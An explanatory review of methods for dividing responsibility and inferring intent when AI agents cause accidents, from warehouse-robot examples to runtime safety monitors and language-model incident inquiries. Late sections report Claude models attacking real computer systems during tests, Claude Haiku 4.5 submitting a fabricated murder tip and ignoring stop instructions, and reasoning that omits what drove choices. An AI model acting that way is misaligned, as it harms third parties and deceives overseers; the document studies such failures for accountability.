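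### Choices that change the shares

Every share compares what an agent did with some alternative. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, divide the credit for a result among one agent's actions in order to train it better, and the user chooses the baseline policy that supplies the alternatives. Their method draws new noise wherever the imagined run departs from the log, as in the warehouse model with independent noise. Replacing only the robot's decision at far then gives these results:

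| Baseline policy at far | Cut in the crash probability |
|---|---|
| always brakes | 0.81 |
| chooses at random | 0.405 |
| the robot's own policy | 0 |

Li and colleagues use the agent's own policy as the baseline in training. An inquiry that used the same baseline would excuse any mistake that a robot makes every time.

"Doing nothing" is not a neutral baseline either. *Did I Do That?* (Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente, 2021) gives the example of a game character who stands near a bomb and loses health unless it moves to the right. Compared with doing nothing, standing still has no effect, even though the character loses health. Likewise, a warehouse robot that receives no new command may keep moving at the same speed.

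The causal model matters as much as the baseline. If the supervisor's figures stay at 0.6 alone and 0.9 with the robot, the Shapley shares are:

| How the noise works | Robot's change alone | Robot's share | Supervisor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.45 | 0.375 | 0.525 |
| Independent | 0.81 | 0.555 | 0.345 |
| Opposite directions | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

The larger share moves from the supervisor to the robot, and the logs are not enough to tell which row is right. Comparing the robot with one that brakes at both points has a similar effect, giving a cut of 0.9 in all three models and so a share of 0.6 for the robot.

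Degrees of responsibility also depend on how the situation is modelled. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes an election in which one voter controls eight votes and another controls fewer. If each must cast all their votes the same way, only the first voter is a cause of the victory. If they may split their votes, the second voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because a 4–4 split by the first would make the second decisive. Their degree would still be 1/2 if they had one vote and the first voter had 1,000.

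These methods also divide responsibility only among the agents in the model, and the model usually leaves out designers and operators. An inquiry could add the designer who set the penalty for braking at far. Under the reward figures used earlier, the robot would have braked there without that penalty. Removing the penalty alone therefore also cuts the crash probability by 0.45, but has no further effect if the robot already brakes at far.

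| Party | Share without the designer | Share with the designer |
|---|---|---|
| Robot | 0.375 | 0.2 |
| Supervisor | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| Designer | – | 0.2 |

The robot's share falls by almost half, although nothing about the crash has changed. A robot cannot pay damages, so if the designer works for the manufacturer, the company would presumably be responsible for both shares, 0.4 in total. Adding the people who configured the supervisor to the list would change the shares again. The inquiry should therefore settle who is on the list, and what each of them could reasonably have done, before anyone calculates a share.

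## Telling intended harm from recklessness and accident

The shares of responsibility that a Shapley value gives the robot and the supervisor do not depend on what either intended, but a court would care a great deal about intent. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes: "even a dog distinguishes between being stumbled over and being kicked". The paper observes that wherever the law penalises an unintentional harm, it almost always punishes the intentional version too, usually with the heaviest penalty available.

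A court cannot observe a defendant's thoughts, so it infers purpose from conduct. Judson and colleagues suggest doing the same for machines. Under this functional view of intent, an investigator asks whether an agent behaved as if it were aiming at harm, and leaves open whether a neural network can want anything. The consequences of the finding for the company that released the agent are then a question of law.

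### How close the robot came to the most dangerous policy

Cano Córdoba and colleagues start from an ideal case, in which an agent that knows its environment perfectly and intends to reach some set of states follows a policy that makes reaching them as likely as possible. They give three reasons why real agents fall short of this ideal: training may stop too early, the agent may be balancing several goals, or it may have trained in a model that differs from the real environment. Their method therefore measures how close the agent came to the ideal.

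Let P(s) be the probability of a crash from state s under the agent's policy, and let Pmax(s) and Pmin(s) be the highest and lowest probabilities under any allowed policy. Then

scope of agency(s) = Pmax(s) − Pmin(s)

intention quotient(s) = (P(s) − Pmin(s)) / (Pmax(s) − Pmin(s))

The scope measures how much the agent's choices could matter. A quotient of 0 means no allowed policy is safer, and a quotient of 1 means none is more dangerous.

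| State | Minimum | Maximum | Trained policy | Scope | Quotient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| far | 0.02 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.375 |
| near-fast | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.30 | 0 |
| near-slow | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1 |

The robot does the worst possible thing at near-slow, but it could change the crash probability there by only 0.1. For a whole trace, Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore weight each state's quotient by its scope:

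quotient(trace) = Σ scope(s) × quotient(s) / Σ scope(s)

The scope of the trace is the unweighted average of the scope at each of its states. The warehouse robot passed through the states far and near-fast, so the scope is (0.48 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.39 and the quotient is 0.48 × 0.375 / 0.78 = 0.23. These figures leave out the crash state, where the scope is zero. Counting it would lower the trace's scope to 0.26 without changing the quotient.

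In their experiments, Cano Córdoba and colleagues require a scope of at least 0.5 for any verdict. A quotient of 0.75 or more is then evidence of intent, and 0.25 or less is evidence against it. The warehouse trace has a quotient just under 0.25, but its scope is too small, so the evidence is insufficient. Cano Córdoba calls the thresholds "reasonable arbitrary choices". He suggests that all parties agree on them beforehand and match them to the legal standard of proof, which is stricter in criminal trials than in most civil ones.

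The result also depends on how well the brakes work.

| Crash probability when braking at near-fast | Scope of the trace | Quotient of the trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.51 |

The robot does the same thing in every row. With weaker brakes, relying on late braking comes closer to the most dangerous thing it could have done, so its quotient rises. Whether that rise is evidence about its aims depends on what it learned about the brakes. If it trained in a simulator where late braking failed one time in five, the extra danger came from an inaccurate simulator.

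### A car that hits a pedestrian

Cano Córdoba and colleagues tried the method on a simulated accident, using a model with about 120,000 states. A car hits a pedestrian at a crosswalk, where a parked truck blocks the view and part of the road is slippery. They compared the car only with policies that keep moving when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because including a car that never moved would lower the minimum and make ordinary driving look more aggressive.

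The quotient was 0.73 and the scope was 0.18 on the recorded trace. The car had behaved almost as dangerously as it could, but its choices made little difference on that road. To get more evidence, the researchers kept the movements of the car and the pedestrian the same and varied where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how careless the pedestrian was, and whether the truck was there. They added these variants in batches of five and averaged the results.

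| Traces examined | Quotient | Scope | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 | |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 | 53 s |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 147 s |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 227 s |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 318 s |

With 21 traces, both figures reached their thresholds, and the method found evidence that the car had intended to hit the pedestrian. Only one of those traces was the accident, so the verdict is mostly about how the car drives in general. Cano Córdoba and colleagues call the variants counterfactual scenarios, but the variants don't preserve the chance events of the real accident, as replays in a structural causal model would. Adding traces until the figures cross a threshold also gives a borderline car repeated chances of a bad verdict. An inquiry could avoid that by fixing the number of variants in advance.

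Cano Córdoba and his colleagues then compared three cars in the same accident. He says they designed the cars by hand to behave differently.

| Car | Traces examined | Quotient | Scope | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hits the pedestrian if it gets the chance | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intent |
| ignores the pedestrian | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | none when the search reached its limit |
| drives cautiously | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intent |

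The ranking is right, even though the three cars were almost impossible to tell apart on the original trace alone. But the same people designed the cars, the accident and the test. Cano Córdoba says that proper validation would need an experiment comparing the quotient with people's judgements of intent. Nobody has yet run one for this method.

The published condition for a collision also looks wrong. Under it, a car and a pedestrian collide if they are within 5 metres of each other either along the road or across it. On a street 15 metres wide, that would include many pedestrians far ahead of the car. The "or" is presumably a misprint for "and", but even then a miss by 4 metres would count as a collision.

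### A robot that is only late

Suppose the warehouse robot is behind schedule and was rewarded in training only for punctuality, so it keeps its speed in every state. Its crash probability is 0.5 in both the far and near-fast states, the maximum in each, and the quotient of its trace is 1 even though it is not trying to crash.

A robot rewarded for hitting people would also keep its speed in every state, because that is always the most dangerous action in this model. The two robots have the same policy, so no calculation on the model can tell them apart. The scope threshold prevents a mistaken verdict here, because the late robot's trace has a scope of only 0.39. It would not prevent one in a variant where braking always works and a robot that keeps its speed hits the worker 80 per cent of the time, because the scope would be 0.8 and the quotient would still be 1.

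Telling the two aims apart requires an action that serves one and hinders the other. Suppose the robot could also wait behind a shelf until the worker stepped out, and that waiting at far could raise the crash probability to 0.9. A crash-seeking robot would wait, but the late robot would not, because waiting takes time. The late robot's quotient at far would fall to (0.5 − 0.02) / (0.9 − 0.02) = 0.55, and the quotient of its trace would fall to 0.66, between the two thresholds, with a scope of 0.59.

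Cano Córdoba expects negligence and recklessness to produce intermediate quotients of this kind, especially in the variants. A driver who means harm waits until the pedestrian is vulnerable, while a reckless driver ignores the pedestrian. The quotient can separate the two only if the model includes a way of doing harm that a careless agent would not make the effort to use.

Many theories of intention also require commitment, meaning that the agent sticks to its goal. Cano Córdoba's test for commitment requires that, from some point in a trace onwards, the quotient stays above a threshold in every state where the outcome is neither practically certain nor practically impossible. That point must come while the outcome is still open, or every trace that ends in a crash would pass. The trained robot fails the test because it braked at near-fast. The late robot passes, so commitment does not distinguish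 it from a crash-seeking robot either.

Cano Córdoba acknowledges a similar problem with faulty sensors. If a car's camera confuses 30 and 80 on speed-limit signs, the car will accelerate to 80 in a 30 km/h zone. Judged by the quotient, it seems to be speeding on purpose, and only where the limit is low. Inspecting its beliefs would show that it was trying to obey the sign. He replies that for other road users this is a systematic flaw, functionally equivalent to deliberate speeding.

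That is a fair reply when deciding whether to take the car off the road, but it is less convincing when deciding how severely to treat the manufacturer. The two cars would also behave differently under a wider test. If an investigator gave each the correct speed limit from a map, only the faulty one would slow down.

### Cross-examining the program

Judson and colleagues built a tool called soid that lets an investigator use an agent's code to answer such questions. In their example, a self-driving car reaches a junction where another car has the right of way and is signalling a right turn. The self-driving car pulls out, the other car goes straight, and they collide. Three kinds of driver could have done this, and an investigator can tell them apart by asking two questions.

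| Driver | Could a different turn signal have made it stay put? | If it had arrived first and the other car was not signalling, would it have waited? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | yes | no |
| Impatient | no | no |
| Crash-seeking | no | yes |

The reasonable driver relied on the signal, while the impatient one would have gone regardless of it. The crash-seeking driver would have given up its turn to lure the other car into its path, perhaps to stage an insurance claim.

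To answer such questions, soid first uses symbolic execution, which runs the agent's program with symbols in place of some input values. For each path through the code, it records the conditions that lead to that path and the decision that results. Together, these records form a logical formula describing what the program does in those situations. An SMT solver, which determines whether any values can make a formula true, then checks the investigator's question against this description.

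A "did" question sets every input to its value in the log. A "might" question covers a family of situations, such as every possible turn signal, and asks whether the agent takes the action in at least one of them. A "would" question asks whether it does so in all of them. If the answer to a "would" question is no, the solver returns a situation in which the agent doesn't take the action, and the investigator can use it to write the next question.

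Judson and colleagues trained three simulated cars with the same code but different rewards. The first received a heavy penalty for crashing and some reward for speed. The second received a reward only for speed, and the third received a large reward for crashing and a small one for speed.

| Question | Reasonable | Impatient | Crash-seeking | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it move? | yes | yes | yes | about 4 s |
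| Whatever the other car signalled, would it always have moved? | no | yes | yes | about 8 s |
| The same, with a third car nearby | no | yes | yes | about 17 s |
| Whatever the other car signalled, and for a range of its positions, would it always have moved? | no | yes | no | 166 to 220 s |

Asking about the signal identifies the reasonable car, and asking about positions distinguishes the other two. Letting the position vary made the analysis more than 20 times slower, because the program had 19 possible paths instead of 3. This slowdown matters because investigators of robots will often want to vary positions and speeds. Asking whether a car would always move took about as long as asking whether it might ever stay still.

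Unlike the intention quotient, soid needs no model of the environment, so nobody has to estimate how slippery the road was. It holds the surroundings fixed while the program decides, so its answers are about what the car would have tried to do. An investigator therefore cannot learn from soid whether braking would have prevented the crash.

The tool also covers the whole program, not only the learned part. Judson and colleagues tested it on a program that classifies people's health risk with a decision tree. The tree was correct, but the program expected kilograms and metres and was given pounds and inches, so it calculated a patient's body mass index as about 0.05 instead of 35 and rated the patient as low risk. An explanation of the tree alone would have missed this fault. Soid took four seconds to establish that some other weight would have produced a high-risk rating.

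The three cars stored what they had learned in a simple form. Judson and colleagues leave deep neural networks to future work, so soid could not yet be used on the warehouse robot. The verifiers that find abductive explanations can be used to answer similar "would" questions about small networks, and Judson and colleagues expect to build on such tools. For now, soid also requires a program that does not randomise. It assumes that the code and logs are genuine, though a manufacturer could falsify them.

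The two questions work because Judson and colleagues knew which three drivers they were looking for. An agent with a more unusual aim could give the same answers as the reasonable driver. In the warehouse case, it would help to ask whether the robot would have slowed down for a worker who was out of its way but about to step into the aisle. The late robot would drive on, while the crash-seeking one would wait for the worker to step out.

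### Intentions defined by beliefs and preferences

The quotient and soid both work from behaviour. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) instead uses the agent's beliefs and values. It represents beliefs as probabilities over different causal models and values as a utility for each outcome. Roughly, the agent intends to affect something by an action if it would not have taken that action had the action made no difference to that thing.

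In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus is having lunch with Sibella. He gains 100 units of utility if Rufus dies and nothing from Sibella's death. He would not plant the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, so he intends to affect whether Rufus lives. He would plant it even if it could not affect Sibella.

This simple test fails if Louis gains 50 from each death, because either death alone would be reason enough to use the bomb. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes such that, if those outcomes were fixed as the action would have left them, some alternative action would be at least as good. Here the set contains both deaths.

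Whether an outcome counts as intended can depend on which alternatives are considered. Suppose a philanthropist chooses a programme that supports five schools and four clinics over one that supports two schools and five clinics. He values each school and clinic equally, and both programmes have the same small overhead. If the alternatives include the other programme, the definition implies that he intends only to support the schools. If the only alternative is to do nothing, it implies that he intends to support both the schools and the clinics, which seems right.

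Whether a harm counts as intended also depends on the variables in the model. In a well-known puzzle, someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting a man stops it before it reaches five others. If the model has separate variables for the hit and the man's death, the person who diverted the trolley intended the hit but not the death, whereas if one variable covers both, they intended the death. Similarly, a robot that learned to nudge people out of its path might intend contact but not injury, and the result of an inquiry could depend on whether the inquiry's model separated the two.

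Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep blame separate from intention. Their degree of blameworthiness is the amount by which an action raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative, reduced if the alternative was costly:

blameworthiness = increase in probability × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The agent's degree of blame is the highest value over all alternatives. N must be larger than any action's cost, and a larger N gives cost less weight. Always braking would have cut the robot's crash probability from 0.2 to 0.02, a difference of 0.18, but under the penalties used earlier it would have cost 4 more than the trained policy. With N = 8 the degree is 0.09, and with N = 40 it is about 0.16. Those penalties came from the manufacturer, so an inquiry that used them as costs would let the manufacturer reduce its own robot's blame by raising the penalty for braking.

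As with the degree of blame, an inquiry can use the probabilities that the agent ought to have had in place of its own.

An agent can also intend a harm without being blameworthy for it in this sense. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, another man would certainly have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. Jones intended the death, but poisoning Smith did not make it more likely, so his degree of blameworthiness is zero. Few courts would accept that as a defence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner reply that in real life nobody could be certain that the other man would succeed.

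### Testing an agent's reasons by guaranteeing the outcome

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in the last step of this definition, which goes from the variable an agent intends to affect to the particular outcome it intends. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner pick the best outcome that the agent thinks possible. Suppose a video service's recommendation algorithm gets its highest score when users fall asleep with the app running, as they sometimes do. The algorithm cannot make anyone fall asleep, yet under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition it intends users to watch only in their sleep.

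Ward and colleagues propose a different test. An agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it. The intention quotient cannot make this distinction because starting the fire is also the most effective way to destroy the car, so Bob's quotient for destroying it would be 1.

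The test gives the right answer for the late robot. If the robot would hit the worker in the same cases even when it braked, it would still prefer to keep its speed, because braking would make it late. It therefore did not intend the crash. If it would arrive on time even when it braked, braking would be just as good as keeping its speed, so it intended to arrive on time. By the same test, a robot rewarded only for crashes intends the crash and does not intend to arrive on time.

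The original trained robot's expected penalty was 4 for keeping its speed at far and 5.3 for braking there. If braking at far led to a crash in every case where keeping speed did, the expected penalty for braking would rise to 6.2. The robot would still keep its speed, so the crashes were not its reason for doing so. Without the penalty for braking at far, it would have braked there, so it kept its speed to avoid that penalty.

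Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intends an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. An outcome that the agent wanted but brought about by accident therefore does not count as intended. In an old philosophical example, a man driving to his uncle's house to kill him is so nervous that he loses control and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle.

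The definition covers only direct intent. The law also recognises indirect intent, which covers almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of passengers when someone bombs a plane to claim the insurance on it. So a manufacturer could not clear its robot merely by showing that the crash was a side effect. But the late robot's crash was far from certain, with a probability of 0.5, so recklessness seems the better description.

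Ward and colleagues also accept the requirement, from work on legal definitions of intent for algorithms, that an outcome can be intended however unlikely it was. The scope threshold makes this requirement harder to meet, because a robot that took every small chance to hit someone might never have enough influence over the outcome for a verdict, unless the variants gave it better opportunities.

All of this assumes that the investigator knows the agent's beliefs and preferences. Inferring the preferences from the reward used in training can give the wrong answer. In the video game CoinRun, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

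Ward and colleagues use this experiment to illustrate a test of intention that relies only on behaviour. The investigator guarantees an outcome and checks whether the agent changes its policy. This agent did not change its policy when the coin was freely available, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. Another agent, trained with coins in varied places, did change its policy, and Ward and colleagues conclude that it intended to get the coin. They prove that the behavioural test agrees with the definition based on beliefs if the agent responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when the new one is strictly better. Few trained agents meet the first condition.

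The test can also go wrong because the change gives the agent new information. GPT-4, a language model, translated instructions for making the explosive C-4 from French into English. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have recognised the text until the user named the explosive, or that the name may have made avoiding harm outweigh being helpful.

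An investigator can avoid some of this trouble in the warehouse by changing an input the robot already receives. If the late robot's network receives the time left before its deadline, the investigator can set that time to an hour in a simulator and run the robot towards the worker again. If it brakes, lateness was part of the reason it kept its speed the first time. If it doesn't, the manufacturer needs another explanation.

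## Applying the methods to language-model agents

The warehouse robot acts in only three states, and its environment is a single aisle. Many newer agents run on a language model, a neural network that produces text in small pieces called tokens. A surrounding program carries out some of the text as commands, such as opening a web page or running code, and returns the results to the model as text. Developers train these models first to predict text and then, partly by reinforcement learning, to complete tasks. Like the robot, such an agent has a policy, but its environment is much harder to model.

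The agent's state is everything the model has read and written so far in the run. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens, so no program can list the states.

A language-model agent may act on the open internet or in a company's own systems. Nobody knows the transition probabilities of these environments, which other people keep changing, and an investigator often can't restore a website to its state before the failure. It is also hard to say what the agent could have done instead. The intention quotient requires the safest and the most dangerous policies available to the agent, and nobody can work these out for an agent with a web browser.

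The agent may also act differently on identical input, because the program usually samples each token from the probabilities the model assigns. A Markov chain can represent this, but a single trace shows only one of the agent's possible behaviours.

These difficulties shrink if the environment is small and someone has already modelled it. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the procedure Gross applied to the bridge-maintenance network, except that a program describes each state to the language model in words and reads an action from its reply. The language models generally did worse than networks trained by reinforcement learning, and running them took up most of the time. The smallest took longest, probably because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. Newer models would do better, but the method would still need an explicit MDP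 and an agent without memory.

### Small Markov chains learned from runs

If nobody can write the model, a program can estimate a much smaller one from recordings. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) does this to predict safety violations while an agent is running. One example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than a set time while the stove is on.

As for a policy graph, an expert first chooses yes-or-no predicates, here whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. With three predicates, the chain can have at most eight states, however much text the model has read. The program then runs the agent repeatedly and estimates the probability of each move between states by counting how often it occurs.

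Plain counting gives a probability of zero to any move that never occurred in the recordings. ProbGuard can correct for this by adding 1 to the count of every move that the expert considers possible:

probability of moving from i to j = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from i to j, nᵢ is the number of recorded moves out of i, and kᵢ is the number of states that could follow i. If a state has two possible successors and the agent went to the safe one on all 30 visits, the unsafe one gets a probability of 1/32, or about 3 per cent. This keeps a rare accident in the model, but the 3 per cent comes from the formula and could be far from the true rate.

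While the agent works, a model checker calculates the probability that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If this probability falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to the language model's input. The warning identifies the rule, the current state and the risky action.

Wang, Wei and colleagues tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent that used the language model GPT-4o-mini. They learned each chain from 30 runs.

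| Monitor | Unsafe | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stops the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stops the agent below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stops the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| warns the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warnings are a better result than the strictest setting, because they cut unsafe behaviour by about two-thirds while the agent still completed four-fifths as many tasks as before. The strictest setting is less impressive because a monitor that stopped every run at the first step would have no unsafe runs.

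The researchers also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system, which does not use a language model. They recorded how long before each violation the monitor raised an alarm in seven scenarios, and how often it raised one in runs that ended safely.

| Threshold | Shortest and longest average warning | Safe runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s and 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s and 23.02 s | 75% |
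| 0.7 | 0.77 s and 38.66 s | 100% |

The 38-second warning came from a setting that also raised an alarm in every safe run. At the setting with no false alarms, three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation. One of those came 0.01 seconds before, which is shorter than the check itself takes (about 0.1 seconds).

Thirty runs are also too few for a guarantee. To be 95 per cent confident that the calculated probability is within 0.1 of the true one, Wang, Wei and colleagues would need between 185 and 1,016 driving runs. A broader guarantee for the household tasks would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs. Even that guarantee would cover only sampling error, not the effect of anything the predicates leave out, such as an earlier message from the user saying she is watching the stove.

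A Markov chain does not represent actions, which is its main drawback for an accident investigator. The move from "in the kitchen, stove on" to "outside, stove on" combines the agent's choice to leave with everything else that happened at that step. The investigator can calculate how risky the situation was, but not how much safer another choice would have been. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, mentions AgentGuard, a system that learns an MDP instead. But like the warehouse robot's log, an agent's own runs contain no evidence about actions it never takes.

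### Which agent and which step

Language-model agents often work in teams, where one might plan, another search the web and a third write code. When a team gives a wrong answer, a developer usually has to read the log to find out where it went wrong. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When benchmark to test whether language models could do this instead. It contains 184 failures from 127 teams. A program assembled most of the teams, but people designed Magentic-One by hand.

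Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later actions to be correct too, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run has several decisive mistakes, they attribute the failure to the earliest.

Suppose a search agent copies a wrong date at step 3, and a checking agent approves it at step 9. Correcting either mistake would have fixed the result, but the benchmark attributes the failure only to the search agent. A developer might gain more from repairing the checker, and a Shapley division would give both agents a share of the responsibility. The definition of a decisive mistake also assumes that every agent acts correctly after the corrected step. The warehouse robot would not have, because it had a second fault at near-slow. Correcting only the decisive mistake may therefore not prevent the failure.

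Three experts labelled the failures by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites the agents had used. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure. They were unsure of between 15 and 30 per cent of their labels and discussed these until they agreed. Replaying a run with the corrected step would be a stronger check on a label, where the environment allows it.

The researchers gave language models the whole log at once, or one step at a time, or asked them repeatedly which half of the log contained the mistake. The best scores were 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step. On Magentic-One's logs, the best score for naming the step was 8.8 per cent. Some methods did worse than random guessing. These scores date from May 2025, when OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 were among the strongest reasoning models. Models have improved greatly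 since, but better models will not remove the ambiguity in the labels. An investigator could reasonably use such a tool to decide where to start reading, but an inquiry should not accept its answer without a replay or a person's check.

Investigators have to find a faulty run before they can look for the faulty step in it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. A first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which Claude reviewed. The second search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

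### Whether stated reasoning can serve as testimony

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act. This seems to give investigators back a readable record of what the agent was trying to do, which they lost when trained networks replaced BDI agents.

Reasoning written before an action can influence it, because the model produces the action from text that includes the reasoning. An explanation requested afterwards is new text based on the log, and it cannot have influenced what the agent did. It may also be biased in the agent's favour. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that a model that produces an unsafe plan can go on to justify it when asked to check its own work.

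The reasoning an agent writes before acting can still omit what drove its choice. An investigator can measure how often it omits a particular cue by adding that cue and repeating the task. Suppose a purchasing agent picks supplier B in 10 of 100 runs, and in 60 of 100 when its instructions mention that a manager likes supplier B. About 50 of those 60 choices are then due to the cue. If the agent's reasoning mentions the manager in only 20 of those 60, at least 30 choices were due to a cue that the reasoning left out. This rate applies only to that cue and that kind of task, so investigators would need to measure it under conditions close to those of the failure.

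The investigator can also edit the reasoning or the facts behind it and see whether the action changes. In the security tests, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. An obvious defence is that the model mistook the real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic tested this on one incident by editing the transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked them, though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. Its apparent belief that the systems were simulated was therefore not necessary for the attack, at least in the edited versions. The result is hard to extend to the other incidents, and a model may still treat an edited transcript as a test, but this is much better evidence than the model's own account.

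### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed further cases in which Claude had taken actions on real websites that it should not have taken. In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, including a page on a Philadelphia police site that collects information about unsolved murders. The model submitted a tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the page described no suspect, and the model left the name and contact fields blank. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

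The immediate cause of the tip was the model submitting the form, since there would have been no tip otherwise. It is less clear what prevented the harm, because officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. If the filter reacted to the blank contact fields, a tip with an invented name might have reached detectives.

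A gap in the model's instructions plausibly explains why it submitted the form rather than leaving it filled in. The instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms in general. This explanation is less certain because, in a different evaluation, the same model submitted several times despite instructions to stop before the final submission, as it expected another confirmation page. Anthropic could test the explanation by running the model on a copy of the police page, with and without a rule against submitting. If the model submitted nothing in 300 runs with the rule, the true rate would probably be below 1 per cent.

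The published evidence on intent is mostly Anthropic's reading of the transcript. The company thinks the model was producing example content, not trying to deceive anyone, though it says its view may change. The police objected to an AI system presenting invented information as if it came from someone who knew about a murder. Both can be right, because a false tip can mislead detectives whatever the model intended. An outside investigator could learn more by giving the model other forms, such as a museum's feedback page. If it made up equally convincing content there, then probably nothing about the police or the murder prompted the tip.

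The record does not contain enough information to divide responsibility. Suppose the two decisions were to leave out a rule against submitting forms and to let the test use any web page. If the rule would have prevented the tip half the time, and excluding police sites would have prevented it every time, the Shapley shares are 0.25 for the missing rule and 0.75 for the choice of pages. If the rule would also have prevented it every time, the shares are equal. Choosing between these figures requires repeated runs of the kind described above.

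The public record is clearest on who was accountable for the false tip. Anthropic ran the test, so no outside customer had set the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the company ended the testing process and added a further check for future tests. Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and, according to the police, told them on 7 October. The police called the two-month delay unacceptable. Of the 81 days between the tip and the notice, 72 passed before the company knew about it, so faster reporting would have helped much less than checking the logs sooner. Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* reports that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties. Whether the company would have owed compensation if detectives had spent weeks on the tip is a separate legal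 question.

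## Using the results with people, regulators and courts

After the warehouse inquiry, a safety manager, a regulator and a judge have to understand its findings well enough to act on them. Researchers rarely check whether people can do this. In one survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 included a study with users.

### Predicting what an agent will do

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game about building bases and armies. A person draws a graph of causes that links nine variables, such as the numbers of workers and supply depots, to the enemy units destroyed. Each arrow belongs to one of the agent's four actions. During training, a program fits an equation to each arrow. To answer "Why build a supply depot?", the program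 follows the arrows from that action to the reward and reports the first and last links. To answer "Why not barracks?", it compares the chains for the two actions and reports where they differ. In one case, the agent had one depot and the model's best number was three, so the program answered that more depots would help to destroy more units and buildings.

The researchers divided 120 people into four equal groups. Each person watched clips of the game, asked questions about them, and then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer 0, so someone who always answered "I don't know" would score 8.

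| Explanation | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| none | 8.53 |
| variables relevant to the action | 8.97 |
| causal chain | 10.90 |
| causal chain in finer detail | 10.20 |

People scored 2.4 points higher with the causal chain than with no explanation, which is about one more correct prediction in eight. The finer version did not do significantly better than no explanation. None of the explanations significantly changed how much people trusted the agent.

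The equations describe how actions change the game, and nothing in them comes from the agent's network. Participants may therefore have learned mainly how StarCraft works. This knowledge is enough to predict an agent that plays sensibly, but it could mislead people about the warehouse robot, whose policy does not act sensibly at near-slow.

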